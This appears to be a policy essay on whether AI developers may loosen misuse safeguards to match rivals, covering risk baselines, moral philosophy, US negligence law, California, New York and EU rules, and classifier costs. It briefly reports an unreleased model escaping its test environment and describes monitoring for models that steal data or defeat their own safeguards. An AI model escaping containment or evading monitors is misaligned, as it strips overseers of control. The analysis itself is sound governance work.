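Moonshot offered an assurance that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models at least three months old. The assurance has a weakness because this limit rises whenever a closed developer releases a stronger model, whether or not that model is well guarded.

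### Fixed and moving baselines

Jide Alaga and Michael Chen address this problem in *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025) by distinguishing two baselines. This is apparently the same workshop paper that the machine-learning conference ICML lists as *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline is a fixed reference point, a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it changes as new models are released.

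Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found that companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. A claim such as "this model adds little risk" can be true on one baseline and false on the other. In the five-step example, the last developer adds 10% to the risk on a post-AI baseline, but total risk is 61% above the pre-AI baseline. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state their baseline clearly, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to bring total risk down by the time it becomes unacceptable.

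The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, gave a similar warning in June 2025. It calls the gradual build-up "risk creep" and notes that an irresponsible company could shift the baseline for everyone. But it also cautions that developers who keep to a fixed baseline may fall behind less careful rivals, and may be unable to maintain it without industry-wide standards. It adds that a fixed baseline doesn't account for changes unrelated to AI. If DNA synthesis became much cheaper, for instance, a comparison with 2021 could confuse the effect of cheaper synthesis with the effect of the model.

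A fixed limit also doesn't determine which developer should reduce its share of the risk when the total is too high. In the five-step example, the developer that breaches the 20% limit has raised the risk by the same 10% as the one before it. If only the latest developer had to reduce its share, the others would have an incentive to relax their safeguards early.

A board can use both baselines, the moving one to estimate how much risk a particular decision would add and the fixed one to see how far total risk has risen. A board that sees only the first estimate could approve all five steps.

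A moving baseline can make safety requirements stricter. Williams and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the requirement tightens as the best systems improve. A competitor clause loosens the requirement because it refers to a rival with weak safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards as strict as "the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information for others to check. Whether that would stop safeguards from weakening depends on whether the baseline means the best current practice, the average or the worst. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the lack of a shared baseline among the field's unsolved problems.

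### What the 2021 and 2023 baselines prevent

OpenAI and Anthropic both use fixed baselines for some capabilities. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal obligations, sorts biological and chemical capabilities into three tiers. A model reaches the second tier if it helps novices create a known threat meaningfully more than unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for new types of weapons if it lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of this baseline.

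Under these definitions, a rival's release in 2026 can't make a dangerous model count as harmless, as it could under a definition like Meta's.

But the fixed baselines cover only part of the problem. OpenAI gives no baseline year in its cyber tiers. The lowest tier includes help "equivalent to publicly available resources", and those resources grow whenever someone publishes a stronger open model. Anthropic also gives no year for known biological and chemical weapons, but this matters less because it has committed to maintaining its existing protections there.

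A fixed threshold also doesn't determine how strong the safeguards must be once a model crosses it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires safeguards that reduce risk to "acceptable levels", but it gives no number or baseline date for judging what is acceptable. Its parts on accepting risk and on safeguards contain no clause about competitors, but they don't require a fixed level of protection either. OpenAI could therefore keep classifying a model as dangerous by 2021 standards while accepting weaker protections because the world of 2026 is already riskier.

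An auditor would have some material to challenge that. OpenAI has to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. If the reasoning depends on a rival's model lacking safeguards, one such condition would be the rival adding them.

### Whether it matters that someone else would do it

The argument for relaxing safeguards also has a moral form, in which a company does nothing wrong by contributing to a harm that will happen anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). People use that phrase to mean either that their contribution is too small to matter or that someone else would do the same thing in their place.

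In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one person's bowl, each has plainly harmed somebody. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, the whole village still goes hungry, but each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, because no villager would notice the loss of a single bean. Glover concluded that such harm is divisible, and that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of it.

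That is a good answer to the developer that adds 10% and calls it negligible, but a weaker one to a developer whose blocked users would all go to a rival. If another bandit would eat any bean I left in the bowl, leaving one would not save anyone from hunger.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) deals with such cases more directly. In one example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither shooter made the victim worse off, given what the other did. If only each act's own effects counted, neither would have done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if that one act makes no difference.

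He also needed a way to keep bystanders out of the set, so he counted only the smallest group whose members could have spared the victim by all acting differently. When a rival AI developer is the only one helping attackers, it could prevent the harm by restoring its safeguards. Once the careful developer relaxes its safeguards too, the harm stops only if both change course. By this test, the careful developer has joined the group responsible, even if the chance of an attack is the same as before.

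When a developer relaxes its safeguards to match a rival, a regulator that could have solved the problem by dealing with one company has to deal with two. This matters much less if the rival's model is open-weight, since nobody can restore safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, can reply that the shooting is a poor comparison because neither shot benefits anyone. A developer that relaxes a safeguard gives biologists and security teams answers that it used to withhold. If attackers can already get exactly the same help elsewhere, keeping the safeguard deprives those people of answers and protects nobody. A rule that still required it would put the company's wish to avoid complicity above the interests of everyone affected.

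I find no fault in that reply when its condition holds, but the condition is hard to establish. Consequentialists also have to count small chances of disaster and the effect on other developers. If relaxing a safeguard adds a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a million people, the expected toll is ten deaths a year. In the table above, the company that relaxes first adds 0.90 successful attacks, but if its example leads the other two to follow, it has helped cause an increase of 1.62. So consequentialism supports relaxing only if an estimate that includes both favours it.

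Most of the people who would die in such an attack are not customers of any of these companies, and nobody has asked them to accept the risk. They face the combined risk from all the companies, however little each one added. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The comparison is imperfect, since an airline's precautions protect its own passengers whatever other airlines do, whereas an attacker can switch to another model. But it does show that companies in other dangerous industries don't usually decide for themselves that a rival's carelessness has changed how much risk the public must accept.

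### Whether restraint by one developer backfires

Anthropic accepts that total risk is what matters to society, but believes that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the world less safe, because the least careful developers then set the pace. If that is right, a rule requiring every developer to hold back regardless of what others do could increase total risk.

Anthropic makes this argument about pausing development. A company that stops training for a year may have an outdated model, fewer customers and little influence on regulation. Keeping a classifier on a model already for sale is much less drastic, because the company can still train new models, sell the current one and study its risks. The classifier would put rivals ahead only if it drove away so many customers that the company could no longer afford to compete.

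That could happen in a particular market. When Fable 5 launched, its biology classifiers were so broad that a biology company had good reason to consider other providers. But a developer can often fix this by making the classifier more accurate or giving vetted users more access, as Anthropic did. The argument would support relaxing a safeguard only if those measures failed and the developer lost enough business to weaken its safety work.

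Anthropic's policy is consistent with this distinction, since it keeps the existing chemical and biological protections fixed. The argument applies more strongly to safeguards that don't exist yet. If a future model needed protections that would take a year to develop, insisting on them would delay its release by a year, which is close to a pause.

Developers have also shown that they can hold back for a time. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Competition can also raise standards. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI's chief executive said the company would match a commitment Anthropic had made about evaluators. These cases weaken the claim that restraint by one company is pointless, but they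 don't show that a company could sustain restraint for long or that the least careful developers would copy it.

### OpenAI's case for shared thresholds

OpenAI responded in late 2026 by asking for rules that would also apply to its rivals. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, argued that technical work inside individual laboratories would not be enough. He called for mandatory national requirements, a voluntary industry effort in the meantime, and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published later that month, added proposals for common measurements and incident reporting to make collective action easier.

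OpenAI made a more specific proposal on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, which favours limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to show at each one that adequate safeguards were in place before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, whereas shared rules would let each developer know what its rivals had to do.

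A minimum standard that every developer had to meet would address the cause of the race, because no developer could justify going below it by pointing to a rival. A careful company would also lose less by complying. Common measurements would make it easier to tell whether a rival had crossed a threshold. But OpenAI has not yet specified where the first threshold would be or what evidence would pass the check. An agreement would also need someone with the authority to judge that evidence and require a pause.

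Like Anthropic's argument, the proposal is mainly about developing more capable systems. A developer could pass a check on how well people can monitor its model and still sell it with weak protections against biological misuse. To keep developers from competing by weakening deployment safeguards, the agreement would need a separate minimum for those safeguards, such as a level of resistance to jailbreaks that outside testers could measure.

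Mandatory rules would also have to cover the right companies. Lehane wants them to apply to the handful of well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable systems, and opposes turning frontier safety policy into "open-weights policy by another name". Yet the rivals most likely to have weak safeguards are open-weight models a few months behind the frontier. If the rules left those models out, OpenAI and Anthropic could still cite Kimi or GLM as a reason to relax their safeguards, even though they could no longer cite each other's models.

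## Liability and regulation

A developer that relaxes a safeguard may have to defend the decision in court after an attack. No US court appears to have decided whether an AI developer is liable for a mass attack that a user carried out with its model, or whether a rival's weaker safeguards would be an excuse. Lawyers therefore have to reason from older cases, such as those involving tugs, asbestos and fertiliser.

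A victim would most likely sue the developer for negligence. They would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury in a way the law recognises. Negligence is mostly state law, so the same facts could lead to different results in California and Texas.

### Duty to strangers

Most victims of catastrophic misuse would never have dealt with the developer. US courts don't usually require a company to protect strangers from other people's crimes. But they expect reasonable care from anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, even if another person's misconduct directly causes the harm. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station had offered cash to the first listener to find a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off course and killed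 its driver. California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had created the danger.

Liability would therefore depend in large part on how a court described the relaxation. The developer would argue that it merely failed to stop a criminal, while the victim would argue that the developer's model wrote the instructions. The victim's description fits well if the developer relaxed the model's refusals or a classifier, since the model itself then gives the dangerous answer. It fits less well if the developer relaxed account monitoring, because that is closer to a failure to police customers.

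OpenAI has already used the first argument to defend itself in a lawsuit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company contends it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and no obligation to alert anyone.

Liability also depends on the kind of harm. Negligence law mainly protects people from bodily injury and property damage, and courts often reject a stranger's claim for purely financial loss. Illness caused by a released pathogen would be a kind of harm the law covers, but a shop's loss of a week's sales because hackers shut down a payment network might not be. Relaxing a cyber safeguard therefore usually carries less legal risk than relaxing a biological one, unless the resulting attack disables something like a hospital.

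### When a whole industry is careless

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand accepted that tug companies had no general custom of supplying radios but still found the owner liable. He wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

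A developer that justified weaker safeguards by pointing to a rival would be making the tug owner's argument in *The T.J. Hooper*, but with less support, since one careless company does not establish a custom. Judge Learned Hand thought common practice was usually reasonable, so it still counts as evidence. At present, that evidence might even help the victim. If other leading developers ran strong biology classifiers, a jury could treat those as the normal standard and conclude that the developer had fallen below it. The developer's position would improve if most of the industry relaxed its safeguards, so a race to the bottom could weaken the legal standard too.

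However, a radio would have helped the *T.J. Hooper* regardless of what other tugs carried, whereas a classifier prevents little harm if every attacker can go elsewhere. The rival's conduct can therefore affect how valuable the precaution is. Hand later offered a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm.

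In the earlier hypothetical case, relaxing the safeguard adds a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a million people, or ten expected deaths a year. If a court valued each life at $10 million, P × L would be $100 million a year. Relaxing the safeguard would be negligent if keeping it cost less than that, including the cost to honest users whose questions it blocks. If nearly every attacker would switch to the rival if the safeguard stayed, the added chance might be only 1 in 10 million, in which case P × L would fall to $1 million and relaxing could be reasonable.

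Courts treat the formula as a guide and seldom ask juries to calculate it. Still, it shows that good evidence about switching could help a developer defend its decision as reasonable, while evidence that a rival is careless would not be enough.

### Removing a safeguard that was already there

Williams and colleagues think the case for liability may be particularly strong when a company recognises a risk, installs a safeguard and later weakens it because of a competitor. Before adding a biology classifier, a developer normally identifies a threat, tests whether its model could help with it, and decides that the model needs a safeguard. Because the records of that work remain after the classifier is removed, the company would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

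The old safeguard also helps to prove that the precaution was practical, because the company was already using it.

Under US rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a precaution that a company added after an accident to prove that the company had been negligent before it. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging repairs, but it doesn't protect a company that installed a safeguard and then removed it before the harm occurred.

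One objection is that this punishes careful companies, which might prefer never to install a safeguard if removing it later would be damaging evidence. But for a leading developer in 2026, never having installed one would be a larger problem than that evidence. The dangers are well known, several companies have published thresholds for them, and *The T.J. Hooper* makes it risky to omit an available precaution.

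A competitor clause also creates records. OpenAI's conditions require it to assess the effect on overall risk and acknowledge the change publicly, so it could hardly deny having considered the danger. But the records could also be its best evidence of reasonable care. They would help in court if they contained weeks of tests, a range of switching rates and answers to the staff who disagreed, and hurt if they contained only one benchmark and a sales forecast.

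A company may also owe more care once others depend on a protection it provided voluntarily. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once it did and ships relied on the light, it had to keep the light in good order or warn them that it was out. Public health agencies or companies that sell synthetic DNA might similarly claim to have relied on a developer's published safeguards. The comparison is weaker for ordinary victims, because most have never heard of a biology classifier and so did not rely on one. Even so, a developer would be safer announcing in advance that it will relax a safeguard, which OpenAI's clause doesn't require.

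### Causation when a rival offers the same help

The usual test of causation asks whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. The victim has to show a more than 50% chance that it would not have. A rival with weak safeguards helps the developer most on this test, because the developer can argue that the attacker would have used the rival's model to cause the same harm.

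The earlier model of 100 malicious users a year can show how much. The safeguards block 90 of them, the two companies' models are equally helpful, and users carry out two successful attacks a year once the developer drops its safeguards entirely. Suppose one of those attacks leads to a lawsuit and the court knows only the averages:

| Share of blocked users who would switch | Attacks that would have happened anyway | Chance that relaxing made the difference |
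| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.74 of 2 | 63% |
| 44% | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| 70% | 1.46 of 2 | 27% |
| 100% | 2 of 2 | 0% |

The victim would win on causation at a 30% switching rate but lose at 70%. Even at 70%, relaxing safeguards still causes about one extra attack every two years, and the developer would pay no damages for these attacks.

A court would look at the particular attacker. The developer would have a strong defence if he had already downloaded the rival's model and used it for similar work, but the victim would have a strong case if he was a beginner who had given up after earlier refusals and returned when the refusals stopped.

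Often nobody will know what the attacker would have done if the safeguard had stayed in place. That uncertainty favours the developer, because the victim normally has to prove causation. Courts occasionally reverse the burden. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither the lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required. Nobody saw them drown, partly because there was no lifeguard. California's Supreme Court required the motel to prove that its failure had not caused the deaths. A victim could argue that a developer which removes a safeguard likewise destroys the best evidence of whether it would have worked. Unlike the motel, however, most developers who relax a safeguard would not have broken a statute.

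Courts also depart from the but-for test when several causes would each have been enough. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is sufficient to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can argue that its own failure made no difference, because exposure at the other four mines would still have been enough. If courts accepted this argument from all five, the worker would recover nothing, so some jurisdictions would hold every company liable for failing to protect its workers.

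This reasoning fits an attacker who got sufficient help from two models better than one who used only the developer's model. All five mines exposed the worker to asbestos, but a rival model that the attacker never opened contributed nothing. The unused model is more like a sixth mine that would have hired the worker if one of the others had not.

The victim could answer that an unused alternative is no excuse, just as a shop that unlawfully sells poison to a murderer can't defend itself by saying he could have bought it next door. The developer could answer that the relevant failure was removing the safeguard, and that this did not cause the attack if the safeguard would not have prevented it. Courts have accepted arguments like the developer's. In *New York Central Railroad v. Grimstad* (1920), a federal appeals court rejected a claim over missing lifebuoys because nothing showed that one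 would have saved the drowning man.

The developer's best defence is probably causation, but only if it can show that the rival's help was equivalent and that the attacker would have used it. Companies may share moral responsibility for a joint harm, but a court has to decide whether this developer's conduct made a legally sufficient contribution to the injury.

### Intervening crimes and other defences

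A later crime can relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability, and lawyers then call the crime a superseding cause. But the wrongdoer usually remains liable if the danger of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can be liable if the stranger steals from the guest. A biology classifier exists mainly to stop deliberate misuse, so a developer that removed one would struggle to argue that such misuse was a superseding cause.

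The developer's best precedents are two lawsuits against fertiliser manufacturers over materials that could go into bombs, brought after the attacks on the World Trade Center in 1993 and in Oklahoma City in 1995. In the New York case, the plaintiff argued that manufacturers could have made their products harder to turn into explosives. Federal appeals courts upheld the dismissal of both suits in the late 1990s, partly because they regarded the bombers' crimes as superseding causes.

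Fertiliser is dual use, like much biological knowledge, and its makers did not intend anyone to build a bomb. But an AI developer has much clearer notice of the danger than they did if it has rated its own model as capable of helping with a mass attack and has published reports about malicious users. The developer may not know about a particular attacker's plan, which is a good defence to a claim that it should have warned the police. A claim over removing a safeguard depends more on whether the general danger was foreseeable.

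Developers may also argue that a model's answers are speech. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, raised this possibility in its coverage of a suit against OpenAI and drew a comparison to the constitutional protection for a book about suicide. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies. Section 230, a federal law, protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. It is doubtful that this protection covers text written by a company's own model, and courts have not settled the question.

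Even a victim with a strong case might not collect much compensation after a catastrophe. At $10 million a life, a million deaths would come to $10 trillion, far more than any AI developer could pay. A company that would go bankrupt long before paying in full has less reason to avoid the largest harms, so lawsuits alone are a weak protection against them.

### Lawsuits over weakened safeguards

Raine v. OpenAI comes closest to testing what happens when a developer weakens safeguards under competitive pressure. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in San Francisco that August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October, alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Sam Altman, the chief executive, moved the launch to May 13 after learning that Google would unveil a new Gemini model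 on May 14. It also alleges that OpenAI cut planned safety testing from months to a week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time.

The parents also allege that OpenAI relaxed its rules on self-harm. From July 2022, the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse content about self-harm. Five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with guidelines saying the model should offer support and crisis resources but "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) identifies the February change as the central new allegation in the amended complaint.

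The discovery led the parents to change their legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, according to *News Alert* (2025), their side's summary of the amended complaint. They also use the old refusal rule to argue, in a product liability claim, that GPT-4o's design was defective. A safer design was obvious, they say, because OpenAI had used it for years. They allege that the defects were a "substantial factor" in Adam's death, which is the wording California courts use for causation.

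OpenAI could argue that the change did not relax its safeguards, because a supportive answer with crisis resources protects a distressed person better than a flat refusal. In a response reported by the Daily Journal, it acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" during long exchanges.

Other families have made similar allegations about competition. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a wrongful-death suit by the mother of a woman who died in July 2025, alleges that Altman rushed GPT-4o to market because he feared OpenAI was falling behind. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also attributes shortened testing to pressure from other AI companies.

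*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed against the company on October 14, after Florida sued in June. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and also of rushing releases with too little testing. A developer that relaxes a safeguard but still advertises the old level of protection could face the same charge of unfounded safety claims, even if nobody has yet used its model in an attack. Private plaintiffs also filed four more suits on October 14 in San Francisco, where California's courts are already handling many earlier ones together. None of these cases appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

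Lawsuits like the one Adam Raine's parents brought against OpenAI over his death differ from catastrophic misuse cases in ways that mostly help the plaintiffs. Raine was OpenAI's own user, and his parents' case doesn't involve a criminal who chose to harm someone else. It would also be odd to argue that another chatbot would have formed the same relationship with him and led to the same death. Williams and colleagues note that accidental harms of this kind probably grow with the number of people exposed to risky models, so a rival's carelessness is a particularly poor reason to relax safeguards against them.

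The alleged motives differ too. The parents claim that OpenAI shortened the testing to compete with Google and adopted the new rules to increase engagement. They don't claim that it copied a rival's weaker safeguards because it thought its own had become pointless. A jury could find for them without deciding whether that reasoning is a defence.

The suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are closer to misuse because the victims were strangers to OpenAI. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed two relatives and then six people at the school. Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account, but that the shooter opened another. Victims and families accuse OpenAI of negligence for not telling the police about the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. The number of claims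 had reached 37 when Global News published *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. If true, this would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger. OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the families' suits, arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear them because the witnesses, records and relevant public institutions are there.

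These suits concern a failure to warn, not a relaxed safeguard. But if the California court decides that OpenAI owed a duty to the people at the school, victims of a biological attack could cite that decision. If the court sends the suits to Canada, the question will remain open in the US for longer.

The litigation also suggests that developers can't count on keeping their records private. In a related dispute, OpenAI failed to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

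Some plaintiffs seek court-ordered safeguards, not only damages. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* covers a woman who alleges that ChatGPT fed a stalker's delusions about her and wants a court to order OpenAI to add safeguards. Such an order could prevent a company from relaxing a safeguard even if its competitor clause allowed it.

### What the rules allow before any harm occurs

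Regulators don't have to wait for an injury. In California, *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, already applies to developers of the most capable models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will soon do so. The European Union has a code of practice for such developers, and the US government has obtained voluntary commitments while Congress considers stronger measures. As of early December 2026, they would affect a relaxation as follows:

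| Rule | Status | Effect on relaxing because of a rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | In force | Permits it if the developer's own framework does |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Much the same, though a regulator may add requirements |
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that signed it | Slows it, and forbids it if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| White House accord | Voluntary | May slow it |
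| Bills in Congress | Not law | Could block it, depending on the final wording |

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, implement, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters. The law doesn't set a minimum strength for classifiers or refusals. A company whose framework contains a competitor clause can therefore relax its safeguards if it meets the clause's conditions, but a company that has promised fixed safeguards would break the law by relaxing them.

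A developer could first change the promise in its safety framework. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that a developer must publish any "material modification" to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, and that the law doesn't define "material modification". The public might therefore learn of a new clause allowing the developer to relax safeguards to match rivals up to a month after it took effect. Using a clause already in the framework may not count as modifying it, so this rule might not require an announcement.

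According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, the penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, which is small for a company that earns billions. A finding that a developer broke its own published rules could cost it more in a later negligence suit.

OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the Frontier Governance Framework, has no competitor clause. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The risks covered include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework, which does contain the clause, treats harm as severe only if it involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If relaxing a safeguard raised the risk of attacks that kill about 200 people, OpenAI might satisfy the clause while breaching the framework it has to follow by law.

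SB 53 also limits a developer's ability to argue that rival models already provide the same help. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model". The exclusion therefore covers help that a malicious user could find in a textbook, but not help available only from a rival's chatbot. It affects which risks a developer's framework has to address. It doesn't require any particular safeguard, but it gives an auditor a good reason to question a developer that uses rival models as its baseline.

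SB 53 does less to stop developers from relaxing many cyber safeguards than biological ones. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon if the harm could be large enough, but it covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The definition may therefore exclude an attack in which a criminal directs each stage with a model's help.

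### New York's RAISE Act

The original version of the bill, which New York lawmakers passed in June 2025, went beyond transparency. It would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule could have barred a developer from relaxing its safeguards even if doing so broke no promise.

Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments to the act and signed them in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align the act with California's law. The act no longer contains the prohibition. According to Davis Polk (2026), large developers will have to implement, publish and adhere to a framework, so a competitor clause would probably have much the same effect as in California.

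The main difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to make and enforce rules. The department could use these powers to require better evidence or earlier notice when a company relies on a rival's conduct. It is less clear whether it could impose minimum safeguards, since the legislature settled on an act about transparency and governance.

### The EU Code of Practice

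The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning severe, large-scale risks. Developers can show that they do so by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they proceed, but they have considerable freedom to set their own criteria.

Williams and colleagues find that the Code appears to let a company compare itself with open models when deciding on security against theft. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, requires theft protection only if a model is at least as capable as some open-weight model on the market. There is little reason to guard a model closely when a thief could download a better one. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a company may make the same comparison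 for "safety mitigations", which include refusals and classifiers.

A developer could apply the same reasoning to its classifiers, but the Code includes the comparison in its security commitment and not in its safety commitment, which suggests the drafters didn't mean it to apply to both. A company might still try to bring rivals into its criteria for acceptable risk, since the Code doesn't ban this outright. It would then have to explain why a high total risk becomes acceptable when another company has caused most of it.

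The Code would at least slow a signatory down. OpenAI says it will reassess a model and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Removing a major safeguard could easily undermine that basis. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the Code, also oversees systemic risk. If management in San Francisco decided to relax a safeguard under the competitor clause, the board in Dublin may therefore need to consider the decision separately.

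### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

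None of this forbids a company from relaxing its safeguards. An outside auditor, if the company gives it the job, could slow the process by asking to see the tests of the rival's model and the estimate of total risk. The January standards could matter more if they cover deployment safeguards as well as internal procedures. The six companies don't include Moonshot or Z.ai, so a developer could still cite their open-weight models as a reason to relax its own safeguards.

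*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, compares three major proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so a company could relax its safeguards unless the government used its blocking power. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see a proposed relaxation before the public did. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That wording more clearly covers a model that breaks into a company unprompted than one that gives a criminal the help he asked for. Victims of misuse might therefore still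 have to rely on negligence law, under which causation is hard to prove.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. It could be the strictest of the three on safeguards, because a regulator could refuse a model whose developer justified weak protections by pointing to a careless rival. But if the developer didn't need fresh approval to loosen a classifier after release, it could win approval with strong safeguards and relax them a month later.

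## What relaxing would gain and lose commercially

Even where the law allows a developer to relax a safeguard, the company has to ask whether doing so would leave it better off. The argument for relaxing is that safeguards cost money and block answers to honest customers, and they do both. But two of the largest costs that AI companies have reported, monitoring models in training and delaying releases, have little to do with the safeguards a competitor clause would usually relax.

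### Computing costs

Anthropic's first published classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%, according to the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this cost and the extra refusals made the system less practical.

The first improvement, checking each answer together with its question, increased the safeguard's compute use by about half, which implies an overhead of roughly 36%. Screening everything with a smaller classifier cut the overhead by a factor of 5.4, to about 7%. The final system uses a linear probe as the first screen and adds about 1%.

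Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Suppose a company of that size spends 40% of its revenue (an invented share) on answering customers' requests, and runs classifiers on all of them. At the 23.7% overhead of early 2025, switching the classifiers off would save about $1.6 billion a quarter, nearly as much as the operating profit of $1.8 billion. At the 1% overhead of 2026, it would save about $67 million.

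OpenAI gave a much larger figure in August 2026, when it put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights. The monitoring covers evaluations and reinforcement learning in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. It also covers any use of tools by Astra, which was then unreleased. The system looks for models that try to steal data, break into other systems or defeat their own safeguards.

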